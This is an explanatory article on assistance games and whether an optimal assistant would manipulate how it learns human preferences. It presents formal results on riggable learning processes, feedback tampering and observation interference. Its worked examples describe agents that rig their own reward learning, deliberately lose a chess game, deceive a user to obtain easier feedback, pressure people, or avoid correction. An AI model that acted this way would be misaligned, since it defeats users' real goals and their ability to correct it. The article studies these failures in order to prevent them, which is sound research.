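# Assistance games and whether an optimal policy would manipulate how it learns the human's reward

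## What an assistance game is and what manipulation would mean in it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working towards the same goal when only the person knows what the goal is. The AI system, usually called the assistant, earns the same reward as the person. It starts out unsure which outcomes produce that reward, and has to learn this from what the person does while also acting itself. AI safety researchers study the model because the more usual arrangement, in which a designer writes down an objective and a machine maximises it, goes wrong whenever the designer writes down the wrong objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

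A system that learns its goal from a person might do better by influencing what it learns, so that the evidence favours a goal that is easy to satisfy. Whether the best policy in an assistance game would do this depends on the details of the game's setup.

### The parts of the game

Most formal work on machine decision-making starts from the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and an agent takes an action. The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward.

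An assistance game adds a second player and hides the reward function from one of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it by these parts:

- a set of world states $s$, which both players see;
- a set of actions $a^H$ for the human and a set of actions $a^A$ for the assistant;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)$, which give the chance of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters. The true parameter $\theta$ fixes which reward function is the real one. Only the human observes it, and it stays the same for the whole game;
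- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$, which pays both players the same amount;
- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, meaning the probabilities of each starting state and each $\theta$ before play, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The human and the assistant both aim to maximise the expected discounted sum of shared rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right]$. No term in this sum directly rewards the assistant for learning or the human for teaching. Both activities still increase the sum, because the shared reward is higher when the assistant acts on the right $\theta$.

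The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and $\theta$. In the 2016 version, the two players then act simultaneously in each round. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the human move first, which makes a round easier to follow. The human, who knows $\theta$, acts. The assistant sees the action and uses Bayes' rule to update its prior over $\theta$ to a posterior. Then the assistant acts, both players collect the reward, and the posterior becomes the prior for the next round.

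The revision needs an assumption about people. An action is evidence about $\theta$ only if people with different values of $\theta$ would act differently, and the assistant needs to know how differently. This assumed link is the human model. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better options more often than worse ones without always picking the best:

$$P(a^H \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(a^H;\, \theta)}$$

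Here $Q(a^H; \theta)$ is the value of the action to a human with parameter $\theta$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the human chooses well. The choice is random at $\beta = 0$ and concentrates on the best actions as $\beta$ grows.

### One choice, read as evidence

A simplified version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office-supplies example shows the arithmetic. The human wants either paperclips ($\theta = 1$) or staples ($\theta = 0$), and each item of the right kind is worth 1. She can make two items on her turn. The assistant can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The prior gives both values of $\theta$ equal probability. The human is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, and in the model of her, each option's value is the reward it brings on her own turn.

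If she wants paperclips, her three options are worth 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives the probabilities.

| The human makes | Probability if she wants paperclips | Probability if she wants staples | Posterior that she wants paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| two paperclips | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| one of each | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| two staples | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

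Before she moves, the assistant's best plan is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever she wants, while 90 of one kind is worth 45 on average. After she makes two paperclips, 90 paperclips have an expected value of about 79, so the assistant should make those.

The same observed choice can lead the assistant to a different plan if whoever specifies the game chooses a different prior or human model. With $\beta = 0.1$, which models someone who chooses almost at random, two paperclips raise the posterior only to 0.55, and hedging remains the better plan by a small margin. Hedging also remains better if $\beta$ is 1 but the prior gives paperclips a one in ten chance, since the posterior then reaches only 0.45.

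### A fixed human, or a second player

Researchers treated assistance as a decision problem before the term "assistance game" existed. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) builds on a framework from 2007 and gives the example of a doorman. A person crosses a grid of rooms towards a destination that the assistant does not know, and the assistant saves effort by opening the right doors. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) sets out the general version, the hidden-goal Markov decision process. Its description of the problem includes the human's policy, which is a fixed rule, not necessarily a good one, that gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal.

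Once the human follows a fixed rule, the assistant is the only decision-maker left. The human becomes part of the assistant's environment, producing actions with known probabilities given the world state and the goal $\theta$. The assistant's problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent acting with part of the state hidden. The full state is the pair (world state, $\theta$), and the assistant observes only the world state. Each human action provides noisy evidence about $\theta$. The assistant does not need to store its whole history, because the current world state and its posterior over $\theta$ are enough to choose optimally.

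Unusually for a POMDP, the hidden part, $\theta$, is set by chance before the first move, and the assistant can't change it. The assistant's actions affect only what evidence about $\theta$ appears and how much. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) loosens the definition so that the human's preference can differ from round to round, but still requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. It proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

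An optimal policy for the POMDP is a best response, meaning the assistant policy that achieves the highest expected reward when paired with that particular human policy. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treats the human as a second decision-maker who can adapt to being watched. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour by assuming that the person is simply doing the task well. The natural target in CIRL is an optimal policy pair, the human policy and assistant policy that together achieve the highest expected reward.

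The full office example shows why the two targets differ. Suppose $\theta$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, a paperclip is worth $\theta$, and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. A human who maximizes the reward from her own turn makes two staples if $\theta$ is below one half, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly one half. The assistant's best response to two staples is to make 90 staples, since $\theta$ then averages 0.25, and its best response to one of each is to make 50 of each.

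Now suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples earn her 1.02 on her own turn, and the assistant's 90 staples add 45.9. One of each earns her 1, but it leads the assistant to make 50 of each, which adds 50. She should give up 0.02 now to gain about 4 later. The two choices give the same total when $92(1 - \theta) = 51$, so $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.45. In the optimal pair of policies, the human therefore makes one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3.

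That gain is tiny, but in other games the difference determines whether the human gets what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot building one of two block shapes, an L or an alternative. From the half-built state, the only good next move for the alternative is a block at the side, while the L allows a block at the side or on top. Suppose the robot assumes the person is perfectly rational and builds as if alone. If the robot's prior probability for the alternative is $b$, a side block raises it to at most $2b/(1+b)$. A prior of 0.3 becomes 0.46, which is still below one half, so the robot builds the L. A block on top also leads to an L, so a person who wants the alternative has no move that gets it. If the robot instead expects the person to choose moves for their effect on it, she can use a side block to signal that she wants the alternative, which solves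 the problem. For the class of games they study, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of best responses, starting from the robot that assumes a solitary builder, reaches an optimal pair of policies.

Optimal pairs are of limited practical use because nobody gets to choose the human's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding an optimal pair also reduces to a POMDP, but its single agent is an imaginary coordinator who gives each player a policy before the human observes $\theta$. They call programming both players in this way clearly infeasible in reality. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell attributed this limit to people's biology, training and upbringing. His doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), includes a setting in which the human's actions serve purely as a code. Performance there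 can be optimal if both players use the same code and arbitrarily bad otherwise. A result about optimal pairs therefore describes the best case, while a result about best responses is only as reliable as the description of the human it assumes.

Many authors use "assistance game" and "CIRL" for the same thing, though Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games, meant as the simplest base case. The broader term is associated with *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), in which Rohin Shah and colleagues compared two ways to build a system that learns what people want. In reward learning, one component estimates a reward function from human feedback and another maximises the estimate. In assistance, a single policy both learns and acts, so it can judge whether finding something out is worth the effort, given how it will use the answer. Shah and colleagues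 also extended the game to cases where each player sees only part of the world, which matters for one kind of manipulation.

### Three things that go by the name of manipulation

The claim that an optimal assistant will not manipulate its own learning is about *rigging*, which means acting to push the learning towards a chosen conclusion. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, warn that an agent which learns its reward function while also maximising it may do this. In the office, the assistant would be rigging if it locked the staple machine, watched the human make paperclips, and counted the paperclips as a sign of what she wants. A crude learning rule would allow this. Under Bayes' rule with an accurate human model, the posterior stays at one half, because a human with no staple machine makes paperclips whatever $\theta$ is.

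Rohin Shah gave a general reason why an optimal policy in a CIRL game would not rig its learning, in a comment that Stuart Armstrong quotes in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. The game contains a true but unknown reward function by construction, so an optimal policy has to treat evidence about it as a Bayesian would, and rigging violates that requirement. This argument holds relative to the game's prior and human model, either of which could be wrong. Armstrong raises a related objection in *Learning and manipulating learning*, where he argues that even a procedure of the form "have a prior, update it based on evidence" can leave room for manipulation, because somebody must first specify how facts about the world bear on facts about preferences.

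Manipulation in the everyday sense means influencing a person in ways they would object to, by flattery, pressure or deceit, and need not involve priors or posteriors. It is a concern for systems trained on people's approval, because a person who can be fooled will sometimes approve of the wrong thing. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) lists the removal of incentives for deception among the advantages of assistance games. This is partly right, because reward in the game depends on $\theta$ and on what happens in the world, so winning approval by a trick earns nothing in itself. But the no-rigging argument does not rule out manipulation in this everyday sense. If the set $\Theta$ leaves out the human's dislike of being pressured, an optimal assistant may well pressure her whenever that gets the paperclips made sooner, even if it updates its posterior over $\theta$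 correctly throughout. The basic game cannot represent a change in what she wants, because $\theta$ is fixed.

An assistant might also restrict what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an action as interfering with observation if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone could reproduce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise, without knowing the true state, but could not do the reverse. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an optimal assistant playing with an optimal human must sometimes interfere in this way, so ruling out rigging does not rule out hiding information. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows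 the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, which are less certain than they might have been but not systematically wrong. Someone who doesn't know the policy and trusts a doctored thermometer can be misled.

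## A child who chooses which parent to ask: learning processes that can be rigged

In an assistance game, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to learn about a reward parameter that is set at random before the first move. Other systems learn their goals by cruder rules, and under some of those rules an agent gains by steering what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues work out which ones, using a formalism that covers any rule that turns an agent's experience into a reward function. They illustrate it with a child who wants career advice.

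The child is deciding between banking and medicine. It will ask one parent and adopt the career that parent names as its own goal. The child earns a reward of 10 if its goal is to be a banker and 1 if its goal is to be a doctor, because the example assumes that rewards come more easily in banking. Whether the child can rig its learning depends on what it already believes about its parents.

### The definitions

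A history $h$ is the complete record of what the agent did and observed. The child asks its mother or its father (M or F) and hears "banker" or "doctor" (B or D), so there are four possible histories. A learning process $\rho$ assigns each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ given the history $h$. The child's process assigns probability 1 to the banker reward $R_B$ after MB or FB, and to the doctor reward $R_D$ after MD or FD.

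An environment $\mu$ fixes how the world responds to each action. There are four here, $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, with the mother's answer written first. The agent does not know which one it is in, and its prior $\xi$ gives each a probability. A policy $\pi$ then has the value

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

The agent scores each history by the reward function it will hold at the end of that history, then averages the scores. It can raise this average by doing better according to a given reward function. The problem is that it can also raise the average by ending up with a reward function that gives higher scores.

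A learning process is *unriggable* for the prior $\xi$ if the average reward function it produces,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and from any point part-way through a history. (One can average reward functions as one averages numbers. An equal mix of $R_B$ and $R_D$ pays the child 5.5.) If the average depends on the policy, the process is *riggable*, and the agent can push it one way.

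A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function is a fact about the environment, so that the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every history

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

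The agent's actions change $h$ but not $\mu$. Whatever a Bayesian agent does, its posterior over $\mu$, averaged over everything it might observe, equals its prior. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable. The reverse does not hold, as the child's rule shows.

### The same rule with different beliefs about the parents

All of these definitions are relative to the prior. Armstrong and colleagues keep the child's rule fixed and change only what the child believes.

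| What the child believes | Chance of the banker reward if it asks its mother | Chance of the banker reward if it asks its father | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

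If the parents always agree, only $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ are possible. The rule $\eta$ assigns the banker reward to $\mu_{BB}$ and the doctor reward to $\mu_{DD}$. The child can learn which of these two worlds it lives in by asking either parent, and nothing it does can alter the answer.

If the answers are independent, the chance of ending up with the banker reward is still one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But no suitable $\eta$ exists. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", the worlds $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely and the child's rule makes the banker reward certain, so $\eta$ would have to assign the banker reward to both worlds. If the child asks its father instead and hears "doctor", $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ are equally likely and the doctor reward is certain, so $\eta$ would have to assign the doctor reward to both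 of those. But $\eta$ cannot assign both rewards to $\mu_{BD}$ with certainty. When the parents disagree, the "right" career depends on which parent the child chooses to ask.

If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it picks its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the optimal policy is to ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues remark that the rule for turning a parent's answer into a reward function is then not really a learning process.

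Extra knowledge made the rule worse because a child can rig its learning only once it can predict its parents' answers. A designer who tests a learning rule on an agent that predicts people badly could therefore miss the problem until the agent's predictions improve.

### An unriggable process that an agent can still exploit

Suppose an agent is about to play chess and a coin toss determines its side. If the toss is heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. If it is tails, the agent plays black and its reward function gives 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

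The process is unriggable. The agent has an even chance of each reward function with or without the swap, so the average stays the same. But after the swap, an agent playing white is rewarded when black wins, and losing at chess is much easier than winning. The optimal policy is to make the swap and then lose on purpose. The definition of "unriggable" constrains only the average reward function, not how the reward function correlates with the agent's situation.

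### Giving up reward under every candidate

A riggable learning process can make an agent waste reward as well as pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the child knows that its parents will disagree, and asking the mother reduces its reward by 1 under either reward function. Asking her is then worth $10 - 1 = 9$ by the banker reward, which the child will hold afterwards. Asking the father is worth 1 by the doctor reward, so the child still asks its mother. But asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 9 by the banker reward, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor reward. The child therefore knowingly chooses the action that is worse under both reward functions.

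Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy does this relative to another if, under every reward function the learning process could produce, each of its possible outcomes is worse than every possible outcome of the other policy.

They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this. Take the case of two candidate reward functions, and suppose policy X beats policy Y in this strong sense. For each candidate, choose a number below anything X could earn under it and above anything Y could earn. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to each candidate equally often, so the average of the chosen numbers, weighted by how often each candidate results, is the same for both. X's value is above this average and Y's is below it, so Y is not optimal.

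A child who can rig its learning isn't always worse off for it. Without the extra penalty, asking the mother is no worse than asking the father by either standard. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves averages, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

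The proof constructs the relabelling, and the same method works for the child. The new banker reward gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the new doctor reward gives −1 for asking the mother and 0 for asking the father. The child expects 1 if it asks its mother, because it will then have the banker reward, and 0 if it asks its father. It therefore asks its mother, although asking the father gives exactly 1 more under either reward. The fault is in the structure of the learning process, and whether it loses the child any reward in a particular case depends on the reward values.

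### From unriggable back to uninfluenceable

Unriggability is weaker than uninfluenceability, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Any unriggable process can be turned into an uninfluenceable one that has the same average reward function after every history. This may require a larger set of environments, with a new prior that predicts the same observations. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

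The chess example needs the larger set of environments. No $\eta$ can work with only two, heads and tails, because after heads the agent has white's reward function if it did not swap and black's if it did. The construction adds environments in which the coin would land one way if the agent swapped and the other way if it did not. The agent can never rule these out, because it gets only one toss and makes only one choice.

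For the child with independent parents, the original four environments suffice, but the reward functions become strange. Where both parents would say "banker", $\eta$ assigns $\frac{3}{2}R_B - \frac{1}{2}R_D$. Where both would say "doctor", it assigns $\frac{3}{2}R_D - \frac{1}{2}R_B$. Where they would disagree, it assigns half of each. If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$, and the average of their two reward functions is

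$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) = R_B$$

just as the original rule requires.

This theorem is less reassuring than it looks, because two processes with the same average reward function after every history also have the same optimal policy. The chess agent in the enlarged model therefore still makes the swap and throws the game, even though its learning process is now called uninfluenceable.

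Uninfluenceability prevents steering, but it doesn't guarantee that $\eta$ describes anything a person wants. The rule "find out what the mother thinks and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is "become a banker, whatever anyone says". So is a single fixed reward that uses the banker standard if the child asked its mother and the doctor standard if it asked its father. Compound rewards like this one also cause problems for assistance games.

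### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues also give a method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable, which they introduce with an example. Suppose a designer tells a new agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent follows the instruction properly, it cannot influence what it learns, because the text already exists. If the designer refers instead to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward and put it in. In a third version, the designer refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

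The general method replaces "if nobody had turned the agent on" with a default policy $\pi_0$, which the designer chooses. For each environment, the new process uses the reward function that the old process would have produced if the agent had followed $\pi_0$:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the agent's actions can give it better evidence about this quantity but can't change it.

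To compare agents with and without the repair, Armstrong and colleagues put the career example on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money is directly north of the start and a stethoscope directly south. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 each turn. The episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, its reward function stays an equal mix of the banker and doctor functions.

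The standard agent uses this learning process unchanged. The counterfactual agent uses the repaired version, with a default policy of walking east three times. That path leads to the mother, so for the counterfactual agent the correct reward function is whatever the mother would say. Armstrong and colleagues treated this as the true reward function when they scored both agents. They trained the agents with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each state, and ran each setup 1,000 times.

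| What the agent knows at the start | Best policy for the standard agent | Its value by the agent's own reckoning | Its true value | Value for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | visit the mother, return, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | visit nobody, take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | visit the father, return, do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
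| The parents agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | visit the father, return, do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent asks its mother a pointless question. It already knows her answer, but its reward function becomes the banker reward only if that answer is actually part of its history. So it walks two squares east, two squares back and one north, which takes five turns and incurs a penalty of 0.5. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The detour also sacrifices reward with certainty, since going straight north is better by both reward functions.

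In the second row, the standard agent visits neither parent, although it knows what they would say. Half of its reward function is then still the banker reward, so getting the money is worth $\frac{1}{2} \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. If it visited its father, it would hold the doctor reward and could get only $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. Both parents would have named the doctor reward, and by that reward the agent scores $-0.1$, the penalty for one turn.

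The third row is the unriggable but influenceable case. A visit to the father takes three turns in all, against five for the mother, so the standard agent asks the father. By its own reckoning, it earns $10 - 0.3 = 9.7$ half the time and $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ the other half, which averages 5.2. The true value depends on whether the mother would have agreed:

- Half the time she would have. The father's answer is then correct, and the agent earns 5.2 on average.
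- Half the time she would have said the opposite. The agent then goes to the wrong square, collects nothing of value and pays for three turns, so it earns −0.3.

The average is $\frac{1}{2} \times 5.2 + \frac{1}{2} \times (-0.3) = 2.45$. The agent saved 0.2 in walking but lost more than half of the true value.

These values can be worked out by hand, but the experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad policies without prompting, though slowly in the third setup. The failure in the third row depends on which parent the designers treat as the authority, but the failures in the first two rows don't, because the detour is wasteful by either reward and both parents would have said "doctor". If the designers had chosen the father, the standard agent would have earned its full 5.2, and an agent that asked the mother would have earned only $\frac{1}{2} \times 5.0 + \frac{1}{2}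 \times (-0.5) = 2.25$. The counterfactual method stops the agent from choosing its adviser and leaves that choice to whoever picks the default policy.

A purely algebraic repair also removes the riggability, but few designers would want the result, which is the same kind of strange mixture as before. The repair starts from a default policy and adds correction terms until the average reward function no longer depends on what the agent does. Suppose that one action always leads to reward $R$, while another leads to $R$ or $R'$ with equal probability. With the first action as the default, the repaired process can leave the agent with $\frac{3}{2}R - \frac{1}{2}R'$, which rewards it for working against one of the goals it might have had.

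The greater drawback is the loss of flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues write that if humans can modify a learning process at run time, "it will almost certainly be riggable", because an agent that can affect whether, when or how people change the process can affect the reward function it ends up with. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide much in advance. Even "ask a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the machine can apply, a problem they leave open. They suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change, though they don't propose one.

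This is awkward because people usually put a human in the loop so that the human can correct the system as it runs. Assistance games avoid the conflict by treating each correction as evidence about a $\theta$ that was already fixed, which is why they count as uninfluenceable.

### Feedback tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) reach the same problem using causal diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They study reward learning, with its separate estimator and maximiser, when the user keeps giving feedback while the agent acts. They call it feedback tampering when the agent influences this feedback to get an easier reward. In one of their invented examples, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife, and then asks her which she would like.

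Their diagrams have a node for each decision, reward and other relevant quantity, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that quantity to its reward. If every path from the quantity to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the quantity is to make it more informative. A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another.

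In the standard system, the agent's actions can affect the feedback it gets, which affects the estimated reward function and so the reward. The agent may therefore get more reward by tampering with the feedback. Everitt and colleagues give a small example. The user wants diamonds, and a reliable expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. It finds a diamond on a quarter of its attempts and can pick up a rock whenever it likes. If it looks for diamonds twice, its expected reward is 0.5. It could instead visit a fool, who says "rock" whatever the user wants, and then pick up a rock. The standard agent does this, because the system treats the latest feedback as correct and gives it a reward of 1 for the rock.

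The two accounts are close translations of each other. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) matches the learning process $\rho$ to the component of Everitt and colleagues' account that turns feedback into a reward function, and the environment $\mu$ to everything outside the agent, including what the user really wants. The main difference is that Everitt and colleagues separate observations into feedback, which determines the reward function, and states of the world, which the reward function scores.

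In a comment on that post, Ryan Carey suggested a way to express the difference between uninfluenceable and unriggable processes in causal terms. He guessed that in an uninfluenceable process, feedback has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, while in an unriggable process the effect is zero only on average. The chess example fits this well, because the swap changes which reward function the agent holds in any particular game, but the changes cancel out over many games. A causal diagram would include the arrow from action to reward function but couldn't show that the changes cancel out.

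Everitt and colleagues describe several ways to remove the incentive to tamper. One leaves the learning process riggable but changes how the agent plans. The agent judges every plan by its current estimate of the reward and assumes that it will always use this estimate. Visiting the fool then has no value, because the plan yields a rock and the agent's current estimate rewards diamonds. The false assumption is essential, because an agent that judges plans by its current estimate but correctly foresees that new feedback would change its later behaviour has a reason to avoid feedback altogether. For example, such an agent would run from both the expert and the fool if they chased it before it had heard from either.

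The agent with the false assumption doesn't run away, but it doesn't look for feedback either. It wanders until it happens to meet the expert or the fool, so the designer has to make good advice much easier to come across than bad. The agent also has no reason to protect the user's ability to correct it, and might remove that ability by accident.

Another remedy makes the learning uninfluenceable by having the agent infer the user's true reward parameter by Bayes' rule, as in CIRL. An agent that knows the fool always says "rock" learns nothing from his answer, so it gains nothing by visiting him. It also has a reason to keep the user able to give feedback, because that feedback helps it learn the true parameter.

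All of this requires an accurate human model, including for situations where the agent has tampered with the feedback. The designer has to supply this model, because the agent never observes the true parameter and so can't learn the model from data. If the model rates the fool as reliable as the expert, the agent may consult both and average their answers. Everitt and colleagues note that even a perfectly Bayesian system can then become overconfident in the wrong reward. They suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the human model, so that people can still correct the model.

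Their counterfactual remedy applies the envelope method to feedback. The agent predicts what feedback it would have received under a safe policy, for example one that explores only the half of the map where the expert lives, and maximises the reward that this feedback implies. Since the safe policy never reaches the fool, the agent can take the predicted feedback at face value, and some errors in the designer's model of feedback matter less. But the designer must find a policy that really is safe, and the agent needs a model good enough to predict events that never happened. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

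The Bayesian and counterfactual remedies still leave the agent with a reason to make the user's feedback more informative. It might do this by forcefully interrogating the user, which would speed up its learning without pushing the result towards either rocks or diamonds. Further assumptions are needed to rule out other reasons to influence feedback. For instance, the feedback must affect the world only through what the agent then does, and the user's wishes must not affect how the world responds to the agent's actions.

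## Cake or death: why an optimal assistant does not rig its own learning

Rohin Shah claimed in a 2020 exchange with Stuart Armstrong that an optimal assistant does not rig its learning, relative to the game's own prior. The exchange began with Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020), where he argued that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself because almost the whole problem is how to update it. Armstrong called the human model a bridging law, and he thought that if this model was poor, the optimal policy would be to manipulate people. Shah replied that this depends on what "an optimal policy" means.

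### Two parts or one agent

Shah described two ways to build the system. In the two-part design, an estimator holds probabilities over reward functions and updates them by a fixed rule. At the end of the episode, it uses its final probabilities to calculate the expected reward of everything that happened. A separate actor with an accurate model of the world chooses actions to maximise this output. Shah agreed with Armstrong that the actor's best policy is to rig the estimator. In the other design, an assistance game, a single policy maximises expected reward under the prior.

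This example, with invented numbers, adapts a puzzle from Armstrong's *Cake, or death!* (2012), named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. A person is equally likely to want cake or death, and the assistant can make one of them. Making cake is worth 1 if she wants cake, making death is worth 10 if she wants death, and making the wrong one is worth 0. Before making anything, the assistant can ask her which she wants, and she will answer truthfully. It can also force her to say "death", without penalty.

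| | Value of asking | Value of forcing the answer "death" |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part design, by the estimator's output | 5.5 | 10 |
| Single agent, by expected reward under the prior | 5.5 | 5 |

Suppose the estimator treats every answer as true, even a forced one. If the actor asks, it makes cake half the time and death half the time, for an average output of (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. If the actor forces the answer, the estimator becomes certain that the human wants death, the actor makes death, and the output is 10, so the actor forces the answer.

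The single agent knows that a person who is forced to say "death" will say it whether she wants cake or death. The forced answer therefore leaves the probability that she wants death at one half, and the best the agent can do after forcing it is make death, which is worth 5 on average, so the agent asks her instead. The two-part design also delivers only 5 on average when it forces the answer, because half of the people who receive death wanted cake.

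Shah gave his own example in the Alignment Newsletter (2020), a weekly digest of AI safety research. A robot infers that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats. It finds apples easier to grasp than bananas, so it throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple and infers that she likes apples. Alice does prefer apples, but the robot would have reached the same conclusion if she had preferred bananas. Shah thought this happens because the designers train the actor, which chooses the robot's actions, but leave the rule for updating its beliefs about the reward as it is, so the actor learns to exploit the rule. He thought most reward-learning setups of the time could fail like this, given a powerful enough optimiser.

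### Why no policy can move the average

The proof is short. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, and let $P(\theta \mid h)$ be the probability the assistant currently assigns to $\theta$. The assistant takes an action $a$ and then makes an observation $o$, which includes what the human does next.

The assistant cannot see θ, so it chooses $a$ using only $h$ and perhaps some random numbers of its own. Since θ cannot change in response to $a$ either, the choice of action carries no information about θ:

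$$P(\theta \mid h, a) = P(\theta \mid h)$$

After the observation, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid h, a, o) = \frac{P(o \mid \theta, h, a)\, P(\theta \mid h)}{P(o \mid h, a)}$$

To find the posterior that the assistant should expect before it observes anything, multiply each possible posterior by the probability of the observation that leads to it, and add up the results. The factor $P(o \mid h, a)$ cancels:

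$$\sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, P(\theta \mid h, a, o) = P(\theta \mid h) \sum_o P(o \mid \theta, h, a) = P(\theta \mid h)$$

The last sum equals 1 because, whatever θ is, the assistant must observe something. The expected posterior therefore equals the current posterior, a result known as conservation of expected evidence. This holds for every action after every history, so applying it one step at a time extends it to every policy.

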